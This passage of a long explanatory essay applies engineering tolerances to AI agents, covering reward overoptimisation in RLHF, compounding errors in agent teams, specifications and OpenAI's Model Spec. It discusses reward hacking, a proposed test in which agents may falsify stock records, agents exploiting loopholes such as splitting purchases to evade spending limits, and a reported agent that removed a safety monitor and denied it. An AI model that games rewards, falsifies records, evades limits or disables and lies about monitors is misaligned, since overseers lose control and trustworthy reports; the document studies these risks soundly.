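| Exact targets, close to the starting model | min KL with vᵢ = θᵢ | slightly the best |

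For exact targets, the training algorithm maximises −KL + Σ ξᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ), where vᵢ is a score and θᵢ its target, and keeps adjusting the weights ξᵢ. When a score is below its target, its weight rises and training pushes the score up. When a score is above its target, its weight falls, and if the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. With lower limits, the weight can't become negative, and in the experiment the intent score drifted above its limit.

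The targets apply to averages. A single reply gets an intent score of 1 or 0, so a target of 0.48 means that 48% of replies should have the right intent. This may have made the squared penalty less effective. If training applies the penalty to each reply separately, as the formula suggests, it penalizes a reply with the right intent (0.52² = 0.27) slightly more than one with the wrong intent (0.48² = 0.23). Moskovitz and colleagues instead attribute the success of the best two methods to those methods' adjustable weights.

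Where the limits were set also mattered. With limits 10% lower, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality, and with limits 10% higher, it overoptimized. Finding the right values took about ten training runs and access to the true quality measure, although a later version searched for them within a single, longer run.

The researchers chose a quality measure that would fall when the two scores rose too far, and didn't intend it to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that training can stop at a known turning point, but not that people would prefer the resulting replies.

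### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, don't need to locate a turning point. They put the score r through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

Here r₀ is the score of a reference answer that the starting model gave to the same question. The result is the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference. The first point an answer scores above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, and the fifth adds 0.011, about a twentieth as much.

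They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement, and the figures below are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0.0% |
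| Score rescaled to its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score made the model lose almost every comparison and more than doubled the length of its answers. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model trained this way wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".

Clipping also caps the reward, but the cap rises with the average score, so the score can keep climbing. Rescaled rewards don't level off at all, yet rescaling did nearly as well as the sigmoid, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping rewards small. Fu and colleagues explain that large rewards destabilize the critic, the part of the training algorithm that predicts future rewards. Levelling off seems to help later in training. When they trained for twice as long, the win rate fell with rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid.

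A ceiling on the reward also limits, in theory, how far training can change the model. Lambert derives the model that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. That is a quantilizer's guarantee, with e^(1/β) in place of 1/q. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which gives e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits, so in their experiments this guarantee was worthless. With an unlimited reward there would be no bound at all.

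The benefit varied between models and training algorithms. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the GRPO algorithm, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B showed no sustained reward hacking under GRPO, and its final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

The sigmoid may have helped less with GRPO because GRPO has no critic. It may also have helped less because GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Two answers that are four and five points ahead of the reference differ by only 0.011 after the sigmoid. If GRPO compares only those two answers, dividing by the spread makes that difference as large as it would have been with the raw scores.

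Even where the sigmoid worked well, it did little to improve the best version a model reached during training. It mainly kept the model near that version for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. The sigmoid also doesn't level off exactly where the score becomes unreliable. The reward model's preferences matched the judge's up to a reward of about 0.8, so a fifth of the reward is still available beyond that point.

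*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calculates the best reward shape instead of choosing one by experiment. It treats training as a game in which the developer sets the reward first, anticipating how the model will respond. The best reward in this game has a threshold structure. In tests that steered a model's answers as it wrote them, GPT-4 rated the method's answers at least as good as those of competing methods in 66% of comparisons on average.

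### Good enough on one score, as high as possible on another

A developer can also apply a threshold when a finished model answers, without retraining it. Chehade and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, call this satisficing alignment, after Simon's idea. At each step, their method takes ten candidates for the next token and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each one. It then looks for probabilities π(z) that

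maximise E[Q₁(z)] − β × KL subject to E[Q₂(z)] ≥ θ

where Q₁ is the expected helpfulness after token z, Q₂ is the expected harmlessness and θ is the threshold. The solution is

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) × e^((Q₁(z) + λQ₂(z))/β)

The weight λ is zero if the threshold is already met, and otherwise just large enough to meet it.

Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and β = 1. The first leads to an answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −14 for harmlessness, and the second to one that scores 2 and −10. With λ = 0, the model picks the first 73% of the time, and the average harmlessness is −12.9. If the threshold is −12, λ has to be 0.25, which makes the candidates equally likely again. The average is then exactly −12, but half of the answers still score −14. Calculating λ exactly for every token would take too long, so in practice the method approximates it, and the average can miss the threshold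 slightly.

The threshold of −12 comes from a test in which GPT-4 judged answers across the whole range of harmlessness scores, from −36 to 0. It judged more than 90% of those above −12 harmless, so up to one in ten answers that meet the threshold could still be harmful.

Chehade and colleagues compared their method with one that maximises a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Theirs was 22.3% better on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, and still met its harmlessness requirement. The weighted sum scored higher on harmlessness, as expected, because it keeps rewarding improvement beyond the required level. But the new method still maximises helpfulness, so it could overoptimise that score. The researchers leave the question of whether thresholds reduce overoptimisation to future work.

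### Making gains count less than losses

Adding up the square roots of two goods favours balance because the square root is a concave function, one whose slope decreases as its input grows. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, apply such a function to each objective before adding them up. Their most successful function is

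f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A gain of 10 on one objective and a loss of 3 on another add up to +7 before the transformation. Afterwards, they add up to 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7, so the agent scores higher by doing nothing.

They tested this function and three others in small grid worlds where an agent had to, for example, deliver bottles without dropping them or reach a goal without leaving doors open. They compared these with an existing method that gives priority to a safety threshold. After training, all the agents did about equally well. During training, no function was clearly the best, but the function above did well in the widest range of cases. Smith and colleagues also argue, but didn't test, that a concave combination could weaken Goodhart's law because the agent wouldn't optimize any single measure too hard.

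Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward with the logarithm of a sigmoid, which is also concave. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying probabilities, so an answer that is almost certainly harmful gets a low total however helpful it is. This transformation had a win rate of only 47.6% in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but that test used a single reward, so it didn't measure how well the function combines several.

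### What each shape would do to the shop's stock

Suppose the shop trains its agent on one of these rewards, where x is the stock.

| Reward | 410 units | 500 units | 590 units | 700 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise: x/500 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| Flat: 1 inside the limits, 0 outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Peaked: 1 − ((x − 500)/100)² | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | −3.00 |
| Levelling: 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 400)/50)) | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

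The flat reward is a plain tolerance. Like the sudden cut-off that Aggarwal and Welleck avoided, it gives training no slope to follow, because the reward is constant while the stock is inside the limits and constant while it is outside. The peaked reward, which is the quadratic loss turned upside down, always slopes up towards 500.

With the levelling reward, more stock always earns slightly more, so the agent stops only when the penalty for another unit exceeds the reward it adds. If the penalty is 0.001 points per unit, the agent stops at about 544 units. At 0.0001 points, it stops at about 664, which is outside the limits. A levelling reward therefore suits qualities such as helpfulness, where more is normally better but the highest scores are unreliable. For stock, the shop needs a reward that falls when there is too much as well as when there is too little.

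### Limits on a faulty measure

A limit doesn't correct the measure it applies to. If the shop's records count 60 damaged units as good ones, an agent that keeps the recorded count at exactly 500 leaves the shop only 440 units to sell. Likewise, a sensible reply can get a METEOR score of 0.23, but so can nonsense that happens to contain the right words. In Moskovitz and colleagues' best methods, the preference for staying close to the starting model helps exclude the nonsense, as a quantilizer's base distribution does.

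Developers need a second, better measure to decide where to set the limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies Moskovitz and colleagues' method to a single learned reward, and again uses a gold model to find the turning point. Chehade and colleagues used GPT-4 both to choose the threshold and to grade the results, so any consistent mistake by GPT-4 would affect both. Developers with a trustworthy second measure could also use it to decide when to stop ordinary training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished system against new human judgments in any case.

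A limit can also come from people's own standards. *Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing* trains an agent to exceed the level that human demonstrators would find acceptable, without working out that level explicitly. In its example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content not to have crashed. For the shop, the standard might be the stock levels that its managers have accepted in the past.

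None of these experiments keeps a real outcome between two limits. Moskovitz and colleagues' exact targets come closest, but they apply to the averages of two imperfect scores. Smith and colleagues describe a two-sided objective for quantities such as temperature, but none of their grid worlds includes one. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model towards an exact length, which is easy to count, but their experiment wasn't about reward hacking.

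The shop could run the missing test in a simulation. It would train one agent to maximise recorded stock and another to keep it between 400 and 600, and let both edit the records. If the second agent falsified the records less often, the range would have reduced reward hacking. In some runs, the shop should make the range hard to reach by honest ordering, because the second agent would then gain most from a false entry.

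## Do the errors of AI agents working together add up like those of parts?

The shop could divide its work among four agents: one to forecast sales, one to calculate the order, one to place it with the supplier, and one to keep the records. How their errors combine depends on whether an error changes a number or makes the task fail.

If the forecast is 4 units a day too low, the next count is 28 units low, and a supplier who rounds the order up makes up for part of the shortfall. Such deviations add, as they do in a stack of parts, so the stacking formulas apply. But if the third agent orders the wrong item, no later step makes up for it. When every step has to succeed and each fails independently with probability p, the chances of success multiply:

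P(all n steps succeed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

At 99% success per step, 100 steps all succeed only 37% of the time.

Placing one order might take eight steps, from reading the stock count to confirming the payment. If each step fails 1% of the time, the order fails in 7.7% of weeks, or about once every 13 weeks. Without the order's 280 units, the stock drops from 500 to 220. The root-sum-square (RSS) plan allowed the shop's deviations to cause a miss in only 0.27% of weeks. Failed orders would cause nearly 30 times as many. Limiting failed orders to 0.27% of weeks as well would require each step to fail no more than about once in 3,000 attempts.

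Adding suits tasks in which agents pass on quantities, such as forecasts, budgets or delivery times. Multiplying suits tasks that either succeed or fail, such as filling in a form or writing a program that has to pass its tests. Many tasks need both, because they can go slightly wrong or fail outright. An agent that rounds an order of 280 units up to 288 causes a small deviation, but one that orders 288 cases of 24 instead of 288 units buys 6,912 units.

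Dependence between errors also has opposite effects in the two models. If the deviations tend to go in the same direction, the total deviation tends to be larger, but if the eight steps tend to fail in the same weeks, fewer weeks contain a failure. If the steps always fail together, the order fails in 1% of weeks instead of 7.7%.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the product formula directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built simulated online services where an agent must do things like renew an expired login or repair a rejected request. They ran 19 models on single subtasks and on chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, 41% of the runs on 20-subtask chains would have succeeded, but 74% did. Both chain figures exclude two groups of chains that no model passed at that length.

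Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier steps it depends on are correct, so some earlier mistakes don't count. Wan and colleagues think the rest is real and arises because a model that handles the early subtasks of a service tends to handle the later ones too. In 77% of failed runs, the agent left the service in the correct state but gave a wrong final answer, and nearly all of these runs came from two of the nine services.

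Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, got a result closer to the formula. For nine models, mostly small or old, a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Success fell especially fast when the agent had to apply a series of edits to a short text, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it. But in long runs the accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which is inconsistent with a constant failure rate. So a good fit to the formula doesn't establish that the steps are independent.

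On other tasks, success drops sharply once the task passes a certain length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, whose success held steady or fell slightly before the drop. The drop came much earlier for web tasks than for database tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It interprets the evidence as showing that a long run often either goes well or goes completely off course. A shop that has tested its agents only on short tasks can't safely use the formula to predict how they will do on long ones.

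### Where the errors enter

For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 records of agents working on software, computer tasks and scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the software tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% wrong after an incorrect one. For computer tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

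Mistakes therefore come in bursts. With the software figures, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, 23% of 30-step runs would contain none. With bursts, 39% do, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs. Some of this clustering may arise because a hard task or a weak model produces more wrong steps throughout, which makes wrong steps follow each other in the combined data even when one doesn't cause the next.

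After making a mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% for software tasks and 19% for computer tasks, although the software agents were worse at noticing their own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software agents can run tests to find out that something is wrong and to check that a repair worked. Without this feedback, agents noticed their mistakes in only about one run in seven.

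Errors in teams of agents also tend to start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that the error that led to failure typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

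These figures need some caution because a language model did the labelling and the sample contains only failed runs. Runs in which a correction worked would mostly have succeeded and been left out, so the study can't measure how often corrections work.

### One model as one misaligned machine

A lathe set 0.1 mm off adds the same average error to every shaft, however many it makes. Similarly, agents built on one language model share the same training, though chance makes their answers differ somewhat. If the model has wrongly learned that sales rise before a holiday, all the agents will tend to forecast too high.

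Suppose each agent's forecast of weekly sales has an error with a standard deviation of 30 units, made up of a shared part of 24 and an individual part of 18 (24² + 18² = 30²). Averaging nine forecasts reduces only the individual part:

√(24² + 18²/9) ≈ 24.7

Nine independent forecasts would reduce the error to 10, but copies of one model can't reduce it below 24, however many the shop uses.

Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So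 did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a team made up of the best model from each of several companies may be less varied than it seems.

Some of these shared mistakes come from errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes such agreement to flawed questions. The other shared errors are still a serious problem for a team that relies on voting.

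In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 80% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

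### Teams with and without a central check

Agents that communicate can also pass on errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted a false statement in the instructions of a team's first agent. In a chain, the statement spread from one agent to the next. Agents were more likely to adopt it when they received it from several others. If each mention has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three mentions have a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance, even though all three come from one source.

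A central checker might stop such errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and total computing budget. In "independent" teams, the agents worked alone and the system simply joined their results. In "centralized" teams, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results.

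| | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification in the work records | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Tasks failed | 53.4% | 63.0% | 53.7% |
| Average number of turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 |

The 17-fold figure in the first row is an estimate, from the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and they could not have failed 17 times as often because a single agent already failed more than half the tasks. When the researchers tried to predict success from several measures at once, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

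Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study different documents side by side, centralized teams scored 81% higher than single agents. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, they scored 50% lower. Central checking also reduced the rate of "numerical drift", in which rounding and conversion errors build up to more than 5% of the true value, from 23.2% in independent teams to 18.3% in centralized ones. For the shop's stock, 5% is 25 units, so many of these errors would be within its limits.

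### Shims, retries and votes

Engineers sometimes compensate for deviations that would otherwise add up. They can measure the gap left after assembly and fill it with a shim, a thin strip of the right thickness, or they can turn an adjusting screw. They can also sort parts by size and match them. If holes and shafts each vary over a band 0.04 mm wide, the gap between them varies over 0.08 mm. Sorting both into four size groups and pairing large shafts with large holes cuts that to 0.02 mm.

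The shop's weekly count works like a shim. Suppose each week adds a random error with a standard deviation of 33.3 units. If the agent orders according to the actual count, it corrects last week's error, and the stock falls outside its band in 0.27% of weeks. If nobody counts and the agent relies on calculated stock, the errors accumulate. After nine weeks the standard deviation is √9 × 33.3 = 100 units, and the chance that the stock is outside the band is about one in three.

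For step failures, the equivalent is to check each step and repeat it if it fails. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a central checker that catches each error with a fixed probability d, which reduces a failure rate of p to p(1 − d). Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step fails 1% of the time, the checker catches 90% of failures, and repeating a step always works. The failure rate per step then falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing the task rises from 37% to 90%.

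Now suppose the checker shares some of the agent's blind spots and never catches the failures they cause. If these failures are a share s of all the agent's failures, the failure rate per step is p[s + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

| Failures in the shared blind spot | Success with one check | Success with two checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 76% | 81% |
| 50% | 58% | 60% |
| All | 37% | 37% |

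A second checker that errs independently of the first removes most of the remaining failures if the models share no blind spot, but it adds only two percentage points if half the failures are in a blind spot that all the models share. In that case, the shop would gain more from a different kind of check, such as comparing the supplier's confirmation with the intended order.

A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic. When Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-task runs. Newer models may do better, and checking a step immediately is probably easier than searching a long record. If a checker caught only 30% of failures, the task in the example would succeed about half the time, even without a blind spot.

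A small model trained specifically to find mistakes did better than the six general models. The researchers also used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task, which is a little like selecting parts that fit. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks.

Choosing among attempts is harder when each attempt has consequences. In Wan and colleagues' tests, every model solved between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models. A shop can have its agent make five forecasts and use one, but if the agent places five orders, the shop may get five deliveries. Retries are therefore safest before a step that the agent can't undo.

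### Setting limits for a team

For a team, as for a single agent, worst-case stacking is the defensible choice for numbers that agents choose themselves, especially if the agents share a model and nobody has measured how their errors are related. Ordinary software can guarantee that each contribution stays within its limits, which a written instruction can't. For example, software that rejects any order outside 240 to 320 units keeps the order's contribution within ±40, whatever the agent decides. The equivalent for step failures is adding up the failure rates. If eight steps each fail 1% of the time, at most 8% of orders can fail, however the failures are related. For long tasks, this sum is useful only if failures are very rare, since 100 such steps give a limit of 100%.

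The shop can justify using RSS only after showing that the deviations are centered and nearly independent. Its plan of four contributions passes only if the correlation between them is below about 0.19, but with 30 weeks of records the shop can estimate the correlation between two contributions only to within about ±0.36. Until it has enough records, the shop should use worst-case addition for errors that agents on the same model may share, and RSS only for the rest.

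Simulation is the better choice when the team's work includes checks, retries or steps that depend on each other, because neither stacking formula covers these. The shop should draw one shared error for all agents built on the same model and add individual errors to it, because drawing every agent's error separately would again assume that the errors are independent. The shop should also run the real team, from forecast to confirmed order, on data from past weeks in a test copy of its systems. Testing each agent alone wouldn't show how often they fail together, or whether one detects another's order for 288 cases.

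## Which tasks can be given a range, and how should it be written down?

A shop can state exactly which stock levels it accepts, and its staff can count the units. Many of the tasks people want to give AI agents are harder to describe, and researchers disagree about how useful written tolerances would be for them. In 2022 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out "specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, quotes this proposal in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and thinks writing such documents is a waste of time.

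### A sensor and a founder

From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked at an engineering research firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package that had to work inside the sun's corona. Byrnes did early-stage design and doesn't claim to be an expert on high-reliability engineering, but saw how those teams worked. The engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in which conditions. They calculated its performance from the tolerances of its components, then compared the calculation with many tests. They took measurements in these tests as well as recording a pass or fail, because a measurement that didn't match the calculation could reveal something they had left out.

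A sensor suits this method. Its specification might require a reading every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, as long as the temperature and vibration stay within stated ranges. Byrnes contrasts the sensor with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the abilities of a very capable person. His example is an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and Amazon's employees invented that business years later. Such an agent would be valuable because it does things that nobody knows how to specify.

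Byrnes still wants AGI to meet the standards of high-reliability engineering, and calls them the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation. The specification would presumably describe the AGI's motives rather than its individual actions, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to write or test such a specification. Byrnes and Achiam agree that AI needs engineering discipline but disagree about whether a long list of behaviors and tolerances can provide it.

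### Specifying only what must not happen

One reply is that developers only need to specify what the agent must not do, such as break the law, and not how to run a business. Byrnes answers that a clever agent that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If the agent obeys their spirit, developers could just write "Don't do bad things", and a longer list would add nothing.

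*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives reasons for a longer list. Intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs on which people disagree, and written rules let people debate those trade-offs and test whether models follow the rules. This is a good argument for writing limits down, since no agent could work out from "run the shop well" that the owner accepts 590 units but not 610. But it doesn't show that an agent will keep to the limits. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

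The loophole argument is also weaker when ordinary software enforces the prohibition. An agent can reinterpret the sentence "spend no more than $2,000", but a bank card that declines larger payments is harder to get around. The agent might still find a gap in the software, for example by splitting one purchase into several.

A reader of Byrnes's post suggested a more precise way to write prohibitions, based on Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents. Engineers name the unwanted outcome and then the states of the system in which it could happen. For example, to prevent lightning from striking a device, they make sure it is never outside in a thunderstorm. If the shop's customers buy up to 46 units a day and the next delivery may come a day late, the shop can sell 46 × 8 = 368 units before it is restocked. Any count below 368 therefore risks an empty shelf, and a lower limit of 400 leaves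 a small margin. This method works only for outcomes whose causes somebody can list.

### Making narrow tasks very reliable

Another reader proposed starting with narrow tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Vehicle engineering makes cars safer even though it doesn't solve every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes replied that the proposal is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car may be 99.99% reliable there but fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain.

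Byrnes distinguishes reliability (doing a specific thing in a specific situation) from robustness (continuing to work when the situation changes). Byrnes thinks language models are better at reliability, and nobody has made one that users can't trick into ignoring its rules.

The difference matters even for the shop. Suppose one week in 50 is unfamiliar, such as a week when a competitor closes, and the shop's agent succeeds in 99.9% of ordinary weeks but only 10% of unfamiliar ones. It will fail about once a year, and about 95% of its failures will be in unfamiliar weeks. The shop could run 1,100 tests on ordinary weeks without a failure and learn nothing about how the agent handles unfamiliar ones.

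Many copies of an AI could check each other, as a third reader hoped, and this can help limit the harm from a few bad ones if the copies fail independently. But agents built on the same model share many of their errors.

### Improving by trial and error

If AI improves gradually, developers might also test each version where mistakes do little harm and fix what goes wrong. Byrnes compares this to testing nuclear weapons of gradually increasing yield when people worry that a large one might ignite the atmosphere. A safe test at a tenth of the yield doesn't make the full-size test safe. Similarly, no safe test could reproduce a world in which millions of very fast AGIs coordinate and invent new technologies.

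This is a strong objection to using trial and error on systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible. It matters little for the shop's agent, because a week at either limit costs about $1,000 and the owner can correct the agent afterwards.

### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can partly deal with unfamiliar conditions by defining the conditions a system is meant for, detecting when the system has left them, and switching to a safe fallback. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles that calls for this approach.

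Suppose the shop's software recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar weeks and hands them to a manager who always handles them successfully. The stock would then miss its range about once in 360 weeks instead of once a year. But the software can only recognise changes that somebody thought to monitor. It can check whether sales have doubled, but it may not detect that one customer is buying everything to resell it. An agent that invents new businesses would also face unfamiliar conditions most of the time, so it would either hand over constantly or work without this protection.

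A range suits a task when somebody can say in advance which results are acceptable, somebody other than the agent can measure the results, the working conditions resemble the test conditions, and a failure would be tolerable. Many tasks only partly meet these requirements.

| Task | What can have limits | What is hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an item in stock | Units at the weekly count | What to do in an unfamiliar week |
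| Answer customers' emails | Response time, size of refunds | Whether a reply was fair |
| Negotiate with a supplier | Price, delivery time, length of contract | Whether another supplier would have been better |
| Found a new business | Money spent, contracts signed, time | What the business should do |

Even the founder in the last row can be given limits on what it uses, although nobody can give it a range for what it should achieve. These limits reduce how much is lost if it fails, without making it more likely to succeed.

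### What OpenAI's new Model Spec shows

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI organised the guidance around five values: serving what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. It also retired much of the detailed guidance, so at first sight Achiam's own company seems to have moved away from detailed specifications.

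*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the guidance OpenAI retired was mostly about style. The guidance on side effects grew. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the strictest prohibitions unchanged. Mowshowitz objects to the label "style", however, because OpenAI also cut or played down passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity.

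Some older rules only compensated for weaknesses in earlier models. One required them to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August had already removed guidance for models that didn't reason before answering.

The revision shows that OpenAI thinks newer models need fewer instructions about matters such as tone, where preferences vary and mistakes do little harm. It doesn't test whether judgment can replace a numerical limit, or show that models follow the values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and notes that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

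Controlling side effects used to be a rule that users could not override, but it is now a default that they can change. Mowshowitz regrets this, though the practical effect may be small because users could already authorise many side effects. A shop that cares about side effects should state its own limits rather than rely on the default.

### Limits that people already write for agents

Developers who want to write such limits have few independent guides, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). But several existing documents and proposals contain useful parts.

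The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) comes closest to a tolerance. It requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand, covering which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. A written record can list the maximum cost, the latest finishing time and the tools the agent may use. In one example, an agent books a business trip with authority to spend $4,000 within 24 hours.

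If the agent can't finish within the scope, it has to tell the user and ask for approval, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that the agent keeps asking about trivial things, because people then get used to approving everything. If the shop's agent asked each week whether it could round 280 units up to 288, the owner would soon stop reading its questions.

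#### Behavior contracts

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes written contracts for agents that work in companies. A contract states the evidence an agent needs, the requests it handles, a set of acceptable outcomes, a way to grade its work, and limits on time, cost and tool use. Any outcome in the set satisfies the contract, just as a machined part passes inspection at any size within its tolerance. The business owner approves the contract, so engineers alone can't change what counts as acceptable.

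Song also distinguishes a missing value from zero. Suppose the stock system doesn't respond and the agent treats the count as 0. To have 500 units left after selling 280 in a week, it orders 780. If the real stock was 500, the next count will be 1,000. Under a behavior contract, the agent must instead say which value is missing, and either wait or pass the decision to a person.

Song's template sets targets for repeated trials of the same scenario. The agent should succeed in all k trials at least 95% of the time for ordinary quality, and 100% of the time for safety rules. With k = 5, the 95% target requires about 99% success in each trial. An agent that meets the 100% target in ten trials could still have a failure rate as high as 26%. Song tests each scenario separately because a new version could raise overall accuracy, for example from 86% to 91%, and still break a rule on personal data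 more often. Song illustrates the method with two cases but has not compared agents with and without contracts in a controlled experiment.

#### Tolerances for being wrong

British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption allowed, for each important service. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a limit on downtime does not catch the typical AI failure. A model that scores loan applications can answer every request on time while its scores become steadily less accurate, perhaps because the firm has started serving a new group of customers. Shelby proposes that firms also set a tolerance for incorrect results, monitor for them, and decide in advance "how bad is too bad", though this is not yet a rule.

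Shelby also insists that firms test their fallback. A plan to return decisions to people won't work if nobody on the staff can still make them. If the shop's managers haven't placed an order for two years, having them take over in the unfamiliar weeks may not help much.

#### Payment mandates

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that agents can buy things for people. If the user is present, they approve the finished purchase. If not, they approve constraints in advance and the agent buys within them. These constraints can include a budget and permitted payment methods. The vendor Eco also lists permitted sellers, a range for the amount, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases.

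A purchase has to rest on proof of what the user wanted that the seller can check, such as a signed mandate, and not only on a language model's interpretation. But a spending limit doesn't control the result. If the item costs $5, a mandate for up to $1,920 a week lets the agent buy 384 units. Buying that many every week would stay within the mandate, but the stock would grow by 104 units a week and pass 600 at the first count.

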